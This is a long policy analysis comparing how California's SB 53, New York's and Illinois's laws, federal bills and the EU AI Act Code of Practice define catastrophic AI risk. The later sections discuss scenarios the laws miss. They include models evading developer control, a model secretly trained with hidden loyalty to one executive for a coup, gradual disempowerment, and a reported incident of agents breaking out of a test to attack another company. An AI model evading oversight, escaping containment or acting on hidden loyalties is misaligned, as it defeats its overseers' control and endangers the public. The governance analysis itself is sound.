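In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the report's recommendations and proposed amendments to include more of them. One would have required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 so that the young AI auditing industry had time to grow. Legislators removed the audit requirement about seven weeks later, although the experts had warned that transparency alone was not enough.

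### From the July text to the September text

The committee analyzed SB 53 once in July and again in September 2025. The two versions describe noticeably different catastrophes.

| Element | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties | More than 100 people dead or seriously injured | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured |
| Money | More than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property, excluding share values |
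| Event | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts one or assists in one | The model conducts one with no meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight |
| Evading control | Included | Included |

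The committee's summaries refer to 100 deaths and then 50 deaths, but both texts count serious injuries as well.

The change to the cyberattack clause removed most human hackers from the definition. Under the July text, a model only had to be able to help a person carry out an attack, so the method used in the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 would have fit. Since an earlier draft covered these hackers, their absence from the final law is unlikely to be an oversight.

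Legislators also dropped the words "scheme, or course of conduct". If a model attacked five electricity companies over six months and did $300 million of damage to each, the attacks would probably have counted as one scheme under the July text, with their losses added together. Combining the losses is much harder under the September text.

The July text separately defined a "dangerous capability" as a model's capacity to do any of the listed things, which was closer to SB 1047's early term "hazardous capability". Legislators later moved the list into the definition of catastrophic risk, which now refers to a model "doing" those things. Under the July text, a model that could plan a nerve agent attack but refused every such request would still have had a dangerous capability. It would have posed a catastrophic risk only if great harm could foreseeably follow, so the change probably had little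 practical effect. SB 53 still requires large developers to describe their thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

The September version also dropped malfunctions from the list of subjects a developer's safety plan must cover. The July version had required the plan to describe how the developer tested for catastrophic risks from "malfunctions, misuse, and foundation models evading" control. That requirement wouldn't have covered every accident, because a malfunction still had to involve a dangerous capability, but it would have explicitly required developers to consider unintended failures.

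The July text would also have required a developer that released a model posing a catastrophic risk to publish its reasons, how it had reached the decision, and the limits of the assessments behind it. This requirement implied that a company might knowingly release a dangerous model. The September text does not include this requirement. It also keeps assessments of internal use confidential, while the July text would have required their publication.

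### Who asked for the changes

In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists thirteen changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns". Besides removing the audits and raising the revenue threshold, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and exempted false statements that a developer had reasonably made in good faith. The list also includes the new exclusions for public information, share values and lawful federal activity, but not the lower casualty figure, which is one of the few changes that broadened the definition.

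The committee did not say which groups wanted which of these concessions. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed it unless legislators amended it further. The committee noted that some groups might not have had time to react to the latest text.

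In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 makes a much smaller concession by letting the Office of Emergency Services designate federal rules that developers can follow in place of the state's incident reporting rules. Meta, which had opposed SB 1047, called SB 53 a step toward balanced regulation. It had set up a political fund to support California candidates friendly to the AI industry.

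Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, but said in its endorsement that it still wanted regulators to have the power to update the rules as the technology changed. Legislators had just taken that power away from the attorney general.

### New York copies California

New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 took its final form. That version barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Less than nine months earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which contained a similar ban.

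The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that includes Meta and IBM, soon campaigned against the bill. In November, a political fund called Leading the Future announced that it would try to defeat one of the bill's two sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores, who was running for Congress. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

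Governor Hochul then proposed replacing most of the text with California's. In December, she and the sponsors agreed that she would sign the bill and the legislature would amend it in its next session, a common arrangement in New York. The sponsors kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and obtained a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The agreement removed the ban on release and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Hochul presented the result as a common benchmark for the country's leading technology states.

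It isn't clear how much the lobbying influenced the governor. The companies wanted a weaker bill, but she might also have preferred to copy a law that another large state had just enacted. Both may be true, since a company that wanted fewer duties could ask for consistency with California without arguing that the dangers were imaginary.

The March 2026 amendment changed the threat model in New York's law as well as the duties it imposes. The first version had no separate pathway for a model that evades control. The amendment added one by adopting California's definition, but it also removed the ban that could have kept such a model off the market. It added the single-incident requirement and the exclusion for public information, and lowered the casualty threshold from 100 to 50.

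Some of the wording may have passed from New York to California and back. New York's June 2025 text covered crimes that a model committed with "no meaningful human intervention", while California's July text still required only "limited human intervention". California's September text then used "no meaningful", and New York later copied the California definition, including that phrase. The order of the drafts makes it plausible that California borrowed the phrase, but the similar wording doesn't prove it.

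### Illinois restores the audits

Illinois's SB 315 uses California's definition of catastrophic risk word for word. Its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. In July 2025, California's committee had proposed nearly the same requirement, an annual check on whether a developer follows its own safety plan, but with a later start date.

OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, including its audit provisions. Its support suggests that such audits are less burdensome than opponents in California had feared, at least for a company of its size.

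### The House bills

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Its definition of catastrophic risk used the casualty and property damage thresholds from California's SB 53, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI systems, but would have let them regulate how people use those systems.

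Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, took months to agree on this. According to LawAI, Obernolte had long looked for a Democratic partner for a bill that overrode state laws. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Claude Mythos's hacking abilities had persuaded her to support such a bill.

In July, they introduced the shorter FRONTIER Act, with three sponsors from each party. The House text is clearly based on SB 53. It keeps the three pathways, the single-incident requirement and the exclusion for share values. It also uses the phrase "theft by false pretense", which replaced "theft by deception" between California's July and September drafts.

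The sponsors changed some of California's wording. The first pathway now covers help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear "or cyber" weapons, and the help must be "not publicly available" rather than expert-level. A developer would no longer need to decide whether a lesson for a beginner counts as expert advice. The bill doesn't define a cyber weapon, but the term naturally includes malicious software. The pathway could therefore cover a model that wrote such software for a human hacker, which would restore part of what California removed in September 2025.

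The bill also drops the requirement that someone be injured before a developer must report stolen weights or a loss of control. In both respects it is closer to California's July draft than to the law Newsom signed.

The bill adds a test, absent from SB 53, for companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Licensed private verifiers would assess whether a developer had reduced its models' catastrophic risks enough for the anticipated benefits to outweigh them. A very useful model could therefore pass with more remaining risk than a less useful one.

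The heavier transparency duties have a lower threshold of more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the same period. A company must meet both conditions, so a laboratory that had raised $5 billion from investors and sold nothing would avoid these duties, as it would in California.

### The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft

Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Senator Ted Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar negotiated a separate bill. Semafor reported that AI laboratories and advocacy groups were commenting on a draft the public hadn't seen. In a social media post quoted by Semafor, Cruz wrote that the bill would address catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". His description leaves out cyberattacks and loss of control, but a social media post isn't reliable evidence of a bill's legal definitions, and other reports describe a broader plan.

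Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the senators discussed a duty of care, under which the secretary of commerce could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This resembles SB 1047's standard of reasonable care, which neither SB 53 nor New York's final law contains. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

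Disagreements with Anthropic held up a deal. The company wanted public disclosures about risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department ongoing power to seek injunctions, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to proposing a bill*, relaying a Punchbowl report. By 29 September, the talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quote Cruz as saying that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

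Anthropic's draft, the AEGIS Act, was still private in November. Its power to block a model has the same harm threshold as California's but covers fewer pathways to that harm.

| Pathway | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Anthropic's draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Help that is not publicly available with any of these or a cyber weapon | Creation or release of a biological weapon |
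| Cyberattacks | Only with no meaningful human oversight | The same, plus help with a cyber weapon | A cyberattack |
| Other crimes | Murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight | The same | Not listed |
| Evading control | Of the developer or user | The same | Of the developer |
| AI research done by AI | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

The draft's weapons pathway is narrower than the one in the California law it borrows from, and would not cover a model that helped somebody make a nerve agent. Its coverage of cyberattacks may be broader, since the news reports mention no condition about human oversight.

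The company's proposed framework of June 2026 has a better test for which developers to cover. According to Baker Botts, it would cover a developer of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. The laboratory with no sales would qualify if it spent that much on research.

None of these bills is likely to pass in its present form. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July, and the House's record of the bill showed no later action as of September. Bills that haven't passed by the end of this Congress in January 2027 will expire. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections. Cruz said afterwards that he hoped the parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats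 hope to move quickly to regulate it*. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing uncertain while a Republican holds the White House.

### AI models that do AI research

Neither the state laws nor the FRONTIER Act's July text names the automation of AI research as a pathway to catastrophe. The omission is most surprising in Anthropic's draft bill, because the company's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists automated research and development as one of four risks and warns that it could amplify the other three. Published descriptions of the bill mention only those three as grounds for blocking a model.

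One defense of leaving automated research out of the definition is that such research doesn't itself injure anybody, and if it produces a model that escapes its developer, the evasion clause applies to that model. But a laboratory whose agents design, train and test its next models may lose the ability to check the agents' work before any model escapes. A duty to disclose how much of the research is automated would help more there than adding automated research to a definition that requires fifty victims.

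Trahan appears to be moving in this direction. Her rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would require developers to disclose recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do most of the work of building new models, and have it audited. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes.

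Writing such a rule will be difficult. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposal by OpenAI, points out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating recursive self-improvement or loss of control. It also objects to OpenAI's plan to have a federal center develop these methods later with the companies it would be measuring. The lack of agreed methods matters less for a disclosure rule than for a test of danger, because a company can report what share of its experiments ran without human review even if nobody knows what share is safe.

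### What preemption would fix in place

Preemption means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. SB 53 similarly stops California cities and counties from adopting their own rules on frontier models.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers covering disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples of what the clause targets. A state could argue that duties already in force when Congress acts aren't "new," but the sponsors' explanation would help a developer answer that argument.

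Under the clause, Illinois would not be able to enforce its audit requirement. California could not extend its incident rule to near misses, because the clause covers "safety or security incidents" of any size. But a state might still be able to require companies to disclose how they prevent medical dosing errors, since those accidents appear to fall outside the federal definition of catastrophic risk.

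A state might even be able to revive SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Read literally, the clause doesn't cover such a ban, because the ban isn't a disclosure rule, an audit or a report. The bill would then displace the milder state laws while allowing a stricter one. A court might hesitate to accept this, particularly because another part of the section protects state rules on the use of AI only if they impose no substantive obligations on developers regarding a model's development or release.

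Another weakness is that California could lose the power to enforce its framework requirement months before the federal one began. Large developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks, but the preemption clause has no delayed start date. The Institute for Security and Technology warns of a similar gap in OpenAI's "reverse federalism" proposal, which would write the three state laws into federal law and then preempt the states.

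The definition of catastrophic risk would become harder to change. Under the July text, a Commerce Department official could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them, and the rulemaking powers don't cover the definition. Only Congress could correct the federal text if experience showed that fifty victims was the wrong number or that the single-incident requirement left out an important danger. That wording comes from California, where legislators settled it in a few weeks in 2025, partly to satisfy opponents.

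Three states define a catastrophe the same way, so on that point developers already nearly have the single set of rules that supporters of preemption usually say they need. The states still differ on matters such as Illinois's audits and New York's shorter reporting deadline. These differences burden companies, but they also let legislators compare the results before choosing a national rule.

In its June framework, Anthropic wrote that Congress should not preempt state law unless it enacts a rigorous regime that at least matches the framework's strongest measures. Even then, the company would limit preemption to the functions that Congress takes over. Its draft bill would override some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which is within that limit. It is more doubtful that the bill meets the first condition, since Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law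 & AI considers it weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Several advocacy groups want a federal minimum that states may exceed. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organizations wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September that Congress should not trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards. They also asked for mandatory safety standards set by the government, and warned that transparency would "continue to fall short" without them. Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, also signed the letter.

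Trahan's rewrite would preempt only state laws that are less stringent than the federal one. Illinois could keep its audits if they were stricter, but it isn't always clear which of two laws is stricter. A state law might cover accidents that the federal definition leaves out but require only a short public notice about them, while the federal law imposes heavy duties on a narrower set of dangers. Congress would have to specify whether stringency depends on the duties, the range of catastrophes, or both.

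## How the EU rules were negotiated

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a product-safety law, with no rules for general-purpose models. Product-safety law starts from a product's purpose, so software that ranks job applicants would have been high-risk under the proposal, while a spam filter would not. A language model that can rank applicants, write poems and explain chemistry has no single purpose, so it didn't fit the scheme.

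Governments noticed this gap before ChatGPT existed. In November 2021, Slovenia, then chairing the negotiations among member states in the Council, proposed leaving general-purpose systems out of the Act. France took over the chair and in May 2022 instead proposed duties for general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses. The Council adopted a position along those lines on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was too late for the release to have shaped the text.

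It had much more influence on Parliament, which voted in June 2023 for separate duties on providers of "foundation models", regardless of how the models were used. Providers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. The article setting out these duties did not mention weapons or loss of control.

Equinet and ENNHRI (2023), the European networks of national equality bodies and human rights institutions, wrote in November 2023 that foundation models had "proven potential for systemic harm" to equality and fundamental rights. They warned that the planned AI Office had no expertise in either subject and wanted it to notify and cooperate with national rights authorities.

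### The dispute of November 2023

That month, the negotiations nearly failed over foundation models. France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that rejected Parliament's approach and supported "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would have published model cards (short descriptions of a model's abilities, limits and test results) and would at first have faced no sanctions for breaking the code.

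The three governments argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself. Like Newsom's later objection to SB 1047, this view fits the hospital's dosing errors, because the software's seller can test it for that use. It does not fit a loss of control inside a laboratory.

France and Germany each had a promising company to protect. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral AI in Paris, argued that the Act should go back to product safety and regulate applications. Cédric O, a Mistral adviser and shareholder, had been France's digital minister until 2022. Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg, also wanted the Act to regulate uses of AI instead of models. The companies had a fair point that compliance costs weigh more heavily on a start-up than on Google. Their position closely matched that of the governments, but this doesn't show how much they influenced the paper. The case for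 protecting an independent European rival looked weaker after Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft in February 2024.

Parliament's negotiators refused to accept self-regulation alone, and the two sides reached a compromise on 9 December 2023. All providers of general-purpose models would have documentation and copyright duties, but only those whose models posed a systemic risk would also have to assess and reduce that risk. The compute threshold for these extra duties was well above the compute used to train any model Mistral had released by then.

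The AI Act kept the three governments' idea of a code, but as a way of meeting a legal duty. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* gives a practical reason for using a code. Product-safety laws usually rely on technical standards, and European standards bodies could not have written any for such a young field in the year before the duties applied.

### Where the wording on control came from

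The Act's language on loss of control and self-replication is in recital 110, and most of it closely follows two international documents from the weeks before the compromise. 28 countries and the EU signed one of them, the Bletchley Declaration, at a summit in Britain on 1 November 2023. The declaration warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and the recital uses the same words.

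The G7 countries had published a code of conduct for AI developers two days earlier, as part of the Hiroshima Process. Its list of risks includes models that copy themselves or train other models, and a chain reaction that could affect an entire city. Both risks also appear in the recital. CSIS describes the Act as inspired by this G7 code.

The G7 list has an American precursor. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, voluntarily promised the White House that they would examine certain dangers, among them a model's capacity to "self-replicate". The same scenario appeared in a European law within a year, though the matching wording doesn't show who introduced it. France, Germany and Italy, as G7 members, endorsed the group's list only weeks before they opposed binding rules for the models it described.

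### The risk list in four versions

Independent experts chosen by the AI Office drafted the Code of Practice. About 1,000 people attended the first meeting in September 2024. According to CSIS, more than two-thirds were academics or individual experts and only 4 percent represented model providers. But providers also had their own workshops with the drafters, where CSIS expected the most important exchanges to take place.

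The table shows how the Code treated each risk in its three drafts and in the final version.

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Cyber offence | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory, as "loss of human oversight" | Mandatory | Mandatory |
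| Manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Automated AI research | Mandatory, as a separate risk | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Possible source of risk |
| Large-scale discrimination | Mandatory, if illegal | Mandatory, if illegal | Optional | Provider must consider whether it is systemic |
| Major accidents | Not on the main list | Provider must consider them | Optional | Provider must consider whether they are systemic |

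The first draft listed automated AI research separately because it could greatly speed up AI development and make it unpredictable, according to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm. The second draft made it an example of how people might lose oversight. A signatory therefore still has to examine automated research, but mainly as a possible cause of lost oversight. If a laboratory's agents improved its models so fast that no government could keep up, but the laboratory stayed in control, the first draft would have covered this much more clearly than the later ones.

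The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) lists "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the risks that signatories commit to treating as systemic, and gives the example of models that make high-stakes decisions about large numbers of people. Three months later, the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) made discrimination optional by moving it to a list of risks "for potential consideration", along with privacy, major accidents and threats to democratic processes. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, mistakenly attribute this change to the second draft.

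The third draft also narrowed the definition of manipulation risk, which remained mandatory to assess. The second draft had mentioned election interference and the distortion of public discourse. The third focused on changing people's decisions, particularly through long exchanges with a model, and gave large-scale fraud as an example. The final definition is closer to the second draft's because it again covers the manipulation of large populations.

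Two slower dangers disappeared from the lists with less controversy. The second draft required signatories to consider "single points of failures" that arise when a whole system relies on a few models, and large-scale harm to human agency. Both fit the scenario in which banks and ministries gradually hand over their decisions to AI. The third draft's optional list omitted both, although it included the stability of the financial system.

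CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, points out that the final Code still requires providers to treat four risks as systemic. Providers now also have to consider others, such as major accidents or damage to users' mental health, but can conclude that they aren't systemic. Torchio and Goodger therefore overstate the change when they welcome the Code for no longer ranking systemic risks.

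The second draft would have required signatories to publish their safety frameworks and model reports, with sensitive parts removed. The third draft required this only where publication was necessary to assess or reduce a risk, and CSET criticizes the final Code for keeping a similar limit. Torchio and Goodger are mainly concerned that the AI Office receives a full report only when a model is released, which may be too late if the model is dangerous inside the company before then.

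### The objections to demoting fundamental rights

On 25 March 2025, the lawmakers who had negotiated the Act and the minister who had led the talks for the governments complained in a letter to the Commission about the third draft of the Code of Practice (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI model providers see EU legislators raise ‘great concern’*). Seven members of Parliament signed it (Agence Europe, *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The letter argued that the Act contains no hierarchy of systemic risks and that legislators had never meant assessing risks to rights and democracy to be voluntary. One of its examples was an AI company that adopts "more extreme political positions" and uses its model to influence European elections (Fortune, 2025).

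Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, objected to the "complex maze of additional narrowing criteria" that a risk had to meet, according to DutchNews' *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations* (2025).

Civil-society groups argued in a joint letter published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025) that an optional list of risks would weaken several duties at once. Outside evaluators would examine only the risks that a company had selected, and the company could refuse to tell its business customers about the others. CDT's own analysis, *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), argued that advanced models make old problems worse through their scale as well as their new abilities.

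The expert chairs said they made the change because they wanted the mandatory list to cover risks specific to high-impact capabilities, as the Act's definition requires. They also considered the demoted risks serious but thought other rules dealt with them better, including the Act's rules for AI systems, the EU's data protection regulation and the Digital Services Act. They believed an open second list would avoid settling on too few risks while the science was so uncertain.

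The first reason is a sound reading of the definition, though it would also cast some doubt on manipulation, which weaker models can do too. The second leaves out the case where many products share one model. Suppose 40 employers buy hiring tools from 40 different suppliers, all built on a model that slightly undervalues applicants with foreign names. Each supplier might find only a small bias in its own tool, but the same applicant would be at a disadvantage with all 40 employers. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh treat such shared failures as a systemic risk in their own right. The model's developer is in the best position to find them.

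Opponents also suspected political pressure. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, told Fortune that the political climate might have played a part. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* reports that someone at a workshop on the Code, whom it doesn't name, described a need to reduce the demands on companies so that Europe wouldn't miss out on AI. Torchio and Goodger cite a finding by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory that industry had privileged access to the Commission. They also cite pressure from the American government, but their source dates from late April, six weeks after the third draft. This evidence doesn't prove that the chairs' legal reasons were a pretext.

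### The companies' objections

Hugging Face made the most detailed case against the first draft's list. Its *EU AI Act* (2024) dismissed loss of control as "speculative" and complained that nobody had clearly defined it or explained how it would cause harm. The company considered weapons a remote concern and argued that automated AI research was at most a factor in other risks. In the second draft, the chairs stated that capabilities are not risks in themselves and stopped listing automated research separately, although the record doesn't show whose comments persuaded them.

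The company mainly wanted the list to cover different risks, rather than fewer. It thought the most likely large-scale harm was accidental damage from immature AI in systems that everyone depends on, and that the draft had largely missed this. It compared this harm to the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a faulty security update crashed computers around the world. It also suspected that the drafters had chosen risks that the largest developers already covered in their own safety policies, which would put smaller companies at a disadvantage.

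Nineteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face itself. That makes it hard to call loss of control speculative, although the complaint about its unclear definition is still partly valid. Hugging Face's point about accidents has also held up well, since none of the four mandatory risks covers an ordinary malfunction like the hospital's.

Larger companies mostly objected to the burden. Torchio and Goodger write that companies, particularly foreign ones, strongly opposed strict rules on copyright and risk and repeatedly threatened not to sign the Code. In early July 2025, Mistral's Arthur Mensch and more than 40 other European executives asked the Commission to delay the Act's main duties by two years. The Commission refused, and Mistral supported the Code when it came out a week later.

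### Who signed

The Commission published the first list of the Code's signatories on 1 August 2025. It had about 26 names, including IBM and most of the leading American developers, but no large Chinese developer. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two European companies that had opposed binding rules in 2023, also signed, though only developers of models with systemic risk have to follow the Code's safety chapter.

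Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called other parts of the Code harmful to innovation. This was an unusual choice, because the safety chapter is by far the longest and contains the disputed list of risks. xAI has to show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. By not signing, Meta gave up the more lenient approach that, according to Torchio and Goodger, the AI Office promised signatories in the first year. Benifei and Michael McNamara, who lead Parliament's working group on AI, welcomed the final text as a compromise that offered a "first level of protection" but worried about how it would work in practice (Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*).

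### The Omnibus of July 2026

The Omnibus amended the AI Act on 27 July 2026 but did not change the duties for general-purpose models or their timetable. It added bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate imagery, two harms that the Code's third draft had made optional for providers to consider.

It also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The chairs had relied partly on these rules in March 2025, when they decided that other laws dealt better with discrimination. Until the high-risk rules apply, a person rejected by a biased hiring tool has to rely mainly on ordinary discrimination and data protection law, which is easier to use against the employer than against the model's developer.

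## Catastrophe scenarios the laws do not reach

Lobbying explains only part of what frontier AI laws leave out. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) examines six catastrophic risks that researchers often discuss. Chin chose weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control because frontier laboratories usually test for them, and these three roughly match SB 53's three pathways. None of the state laws has a pathway for the other three risks, which are gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk.

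Chin also compares the risks by features such as whether anyone intends the harm and how many AI systems are involved. A biological attack is deliberate, involves one model and causes harm directly, so it is fairly easy to define in a statute. The scenarios below lack at least one of these features or fall outside the laws' scope for another reason.

| Scenario | Main obstacle in SB 53 | Main obstacle in the EU rules |
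|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | No single incident and no listed pathway | The risk may not be specific to the most advanced models |
| Seizure of power by a small group | A person directs the model, which may obey its developer and user | Harm may not spread along the value chain |
| Military use | Exclusion of lawful federal activity | Exclusion of defence and national security |
| Many interacting agents | No agent does anything on the list | Each provider assesses only its own model |
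| Dangerous model below the compute trigger | Not a frontier model | Probably not among the most advanced models |
| Automated AI research inside a company | Faster research is not a listed pathway | The model may not be on the market |

### Slow harms

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the future without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a coordinated grab for power by AI systems. According to the paper, institutions serve people reasonably well today because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy, and because economies and states depend on their work. In the United States, pay for labor has made up about 60 percent of the economy for over a century, so a government that relies on taxes has good reason to keep workers healthy and productive.

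If AI systems can do most work more cheaply than people, companies and governments have less reason to serve people's interests. A company that insists on human review of every decision loses business to one that doesn't. Workers earn less, so what they want has less effect on what companies produce. A state that collects most of its taxes from AI profits depends less on its citizens, and the companies earning those profits can spend some of the money on influencing politics. Kulveit and colleagues think people might live comfortably for a long time while losing influence over how society is run. In a worse version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. Making each model obey its designers wouldn't prevent this, because obedient models could replace people just as well.

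This scenario meets several parts of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Frontier models would contribute materially to the outcome, at least collectively. Researchers have described the danger in print, so a developer would struggle to call it unforeseeable. If people eventually couldn't buy food, deaths would far exceed the law's threshold of fifty. But the deaths would not come from a single incident, as the definition requires. Removing that requirement wouldn't be enough to cover the scenario, because no model attacks anyone, commits a crime or evades control. Each customer gets the service it ordered, and voters may approve of the savings.

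The EU's definition comes closer to covering this scenario. The harm would affect society as a whole and the Union market, and it would spread along the value chain as companies built products on the same models. But the definition also requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and older models may already be causing much of the change. Even if the Commission overcame that objection, one provider could do little to reduce the risk, since its customers could buy the same labor from a competitor.

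Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes decisive catastrophes, which happen in one overwhelming event, from accumulative ones, in which smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. It quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who uses "catastrophe" in the usual sense of "a single decisive event". SB 53 also requires a single incident, although its threshold for harm is far lower.

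Suppose AI-assisted fraud drains people's savings for six years, faked recordings make voters distrust genuine evidence, and repeated cyberattacks weaken the banks. An ordinary bank failure then brings down the payment system, and hundreds of people die in the resulting disorder. The collapse is arguably a single incident with more than fifty victims, but it falls outside SB 53's definition if the earlier attacks were each too small to count and no frontier model did anything on the definition's list during the collapse. The EU's Code of Practice allows for cascading harms, which gives a provider more reason to consider the combined effect. But a provider that sees only its own model's share of the fraud may find that share acceptable.

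*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes both the gradual disempowerment and the accumulative accounts for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. This assumption is a weakness, because if models stopped improving while they still needed supervision, people would keep much of their bargaining power and governments would have years to adapt. The criticism does less damage to the accumulative account, because fraud and cyberattacks can weaken a country without further progress in AI.

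### A small group seizes power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes a much faster way for most people to lose power. A coup normally needs the help of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems able to do their jobs would remove this check. Davidson and his colleagues worry about systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with a secret loyalty, and a small group's exclusive access to abilities such as hacking and military planning. The plotters could be politicians, officers or the heads of an AI company.

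An executive at a frontier AI laboratory could secretly train a model to obey him, and the army and several ministries could then buy it. On his signal, the model would lock officials out of their computers and send armed drones to surround the parliament.

A bloodless takeover would not reach SB 53's harm threshold, but a developer could easily foresee that a coup might kill more than fifty people. The pathway is harder to establish because the executive directs the model, so it doesn't clearly act without meaningful human oversight. The evasion clause fits better. The company is the legal developer, and a model that secretly obeys one executive has arguably evaded the company's control. It has also evaded the control of its user, the army.

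SB 53 could cover a model's secret loyalty, but it would do much less about an open one. If a developer's board approved a model that obeyed a president, and the president used it to replace disobedient officers, the model would have obeyed both its developer and its user.

The EU's definition divides these cases in a similar way. A hidden loyalty satisfies the value-chain requirement because it could spread to every product built on the model. If a small group keeps a powerful hacking model to itself, the requirement is not met, even though the group could endanger public security and fundamental rights across Europe.

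Under both laws, the company assesses its own risks, so the executive in this example might control the assessment. Under SB 53, an employee responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks could report the hidden training to the attorney general. But such an employee would first have to discover the training, which the plotters would try to prevent.

### Government and military use

SB 53 excludes risks from the "lawful activity of the federal government". A coup is unlawful, so the exclusion wouldn't cover one carried out by a president. It could cover the lawful steps that make a coup possible, such as putting one model in charge of thousands of military drones. The exclusion doesn't extend to foreign governments or California's police.

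Suppose the US Army lawfully uses a frontier model to select targets, and the model mistakes a wedding for a military convoy. An officer approves the strike, which kills seventy people. SB 53's exclusion applies, but the case would probably fall outside the law even without it. The officer's approval may count as meaningful oversight, and a mistaken strike in war isn't ordinarily murder. If the Canadian army made the same mistake, the exclusion wouldn't apply, but the other two obstacles would remain.

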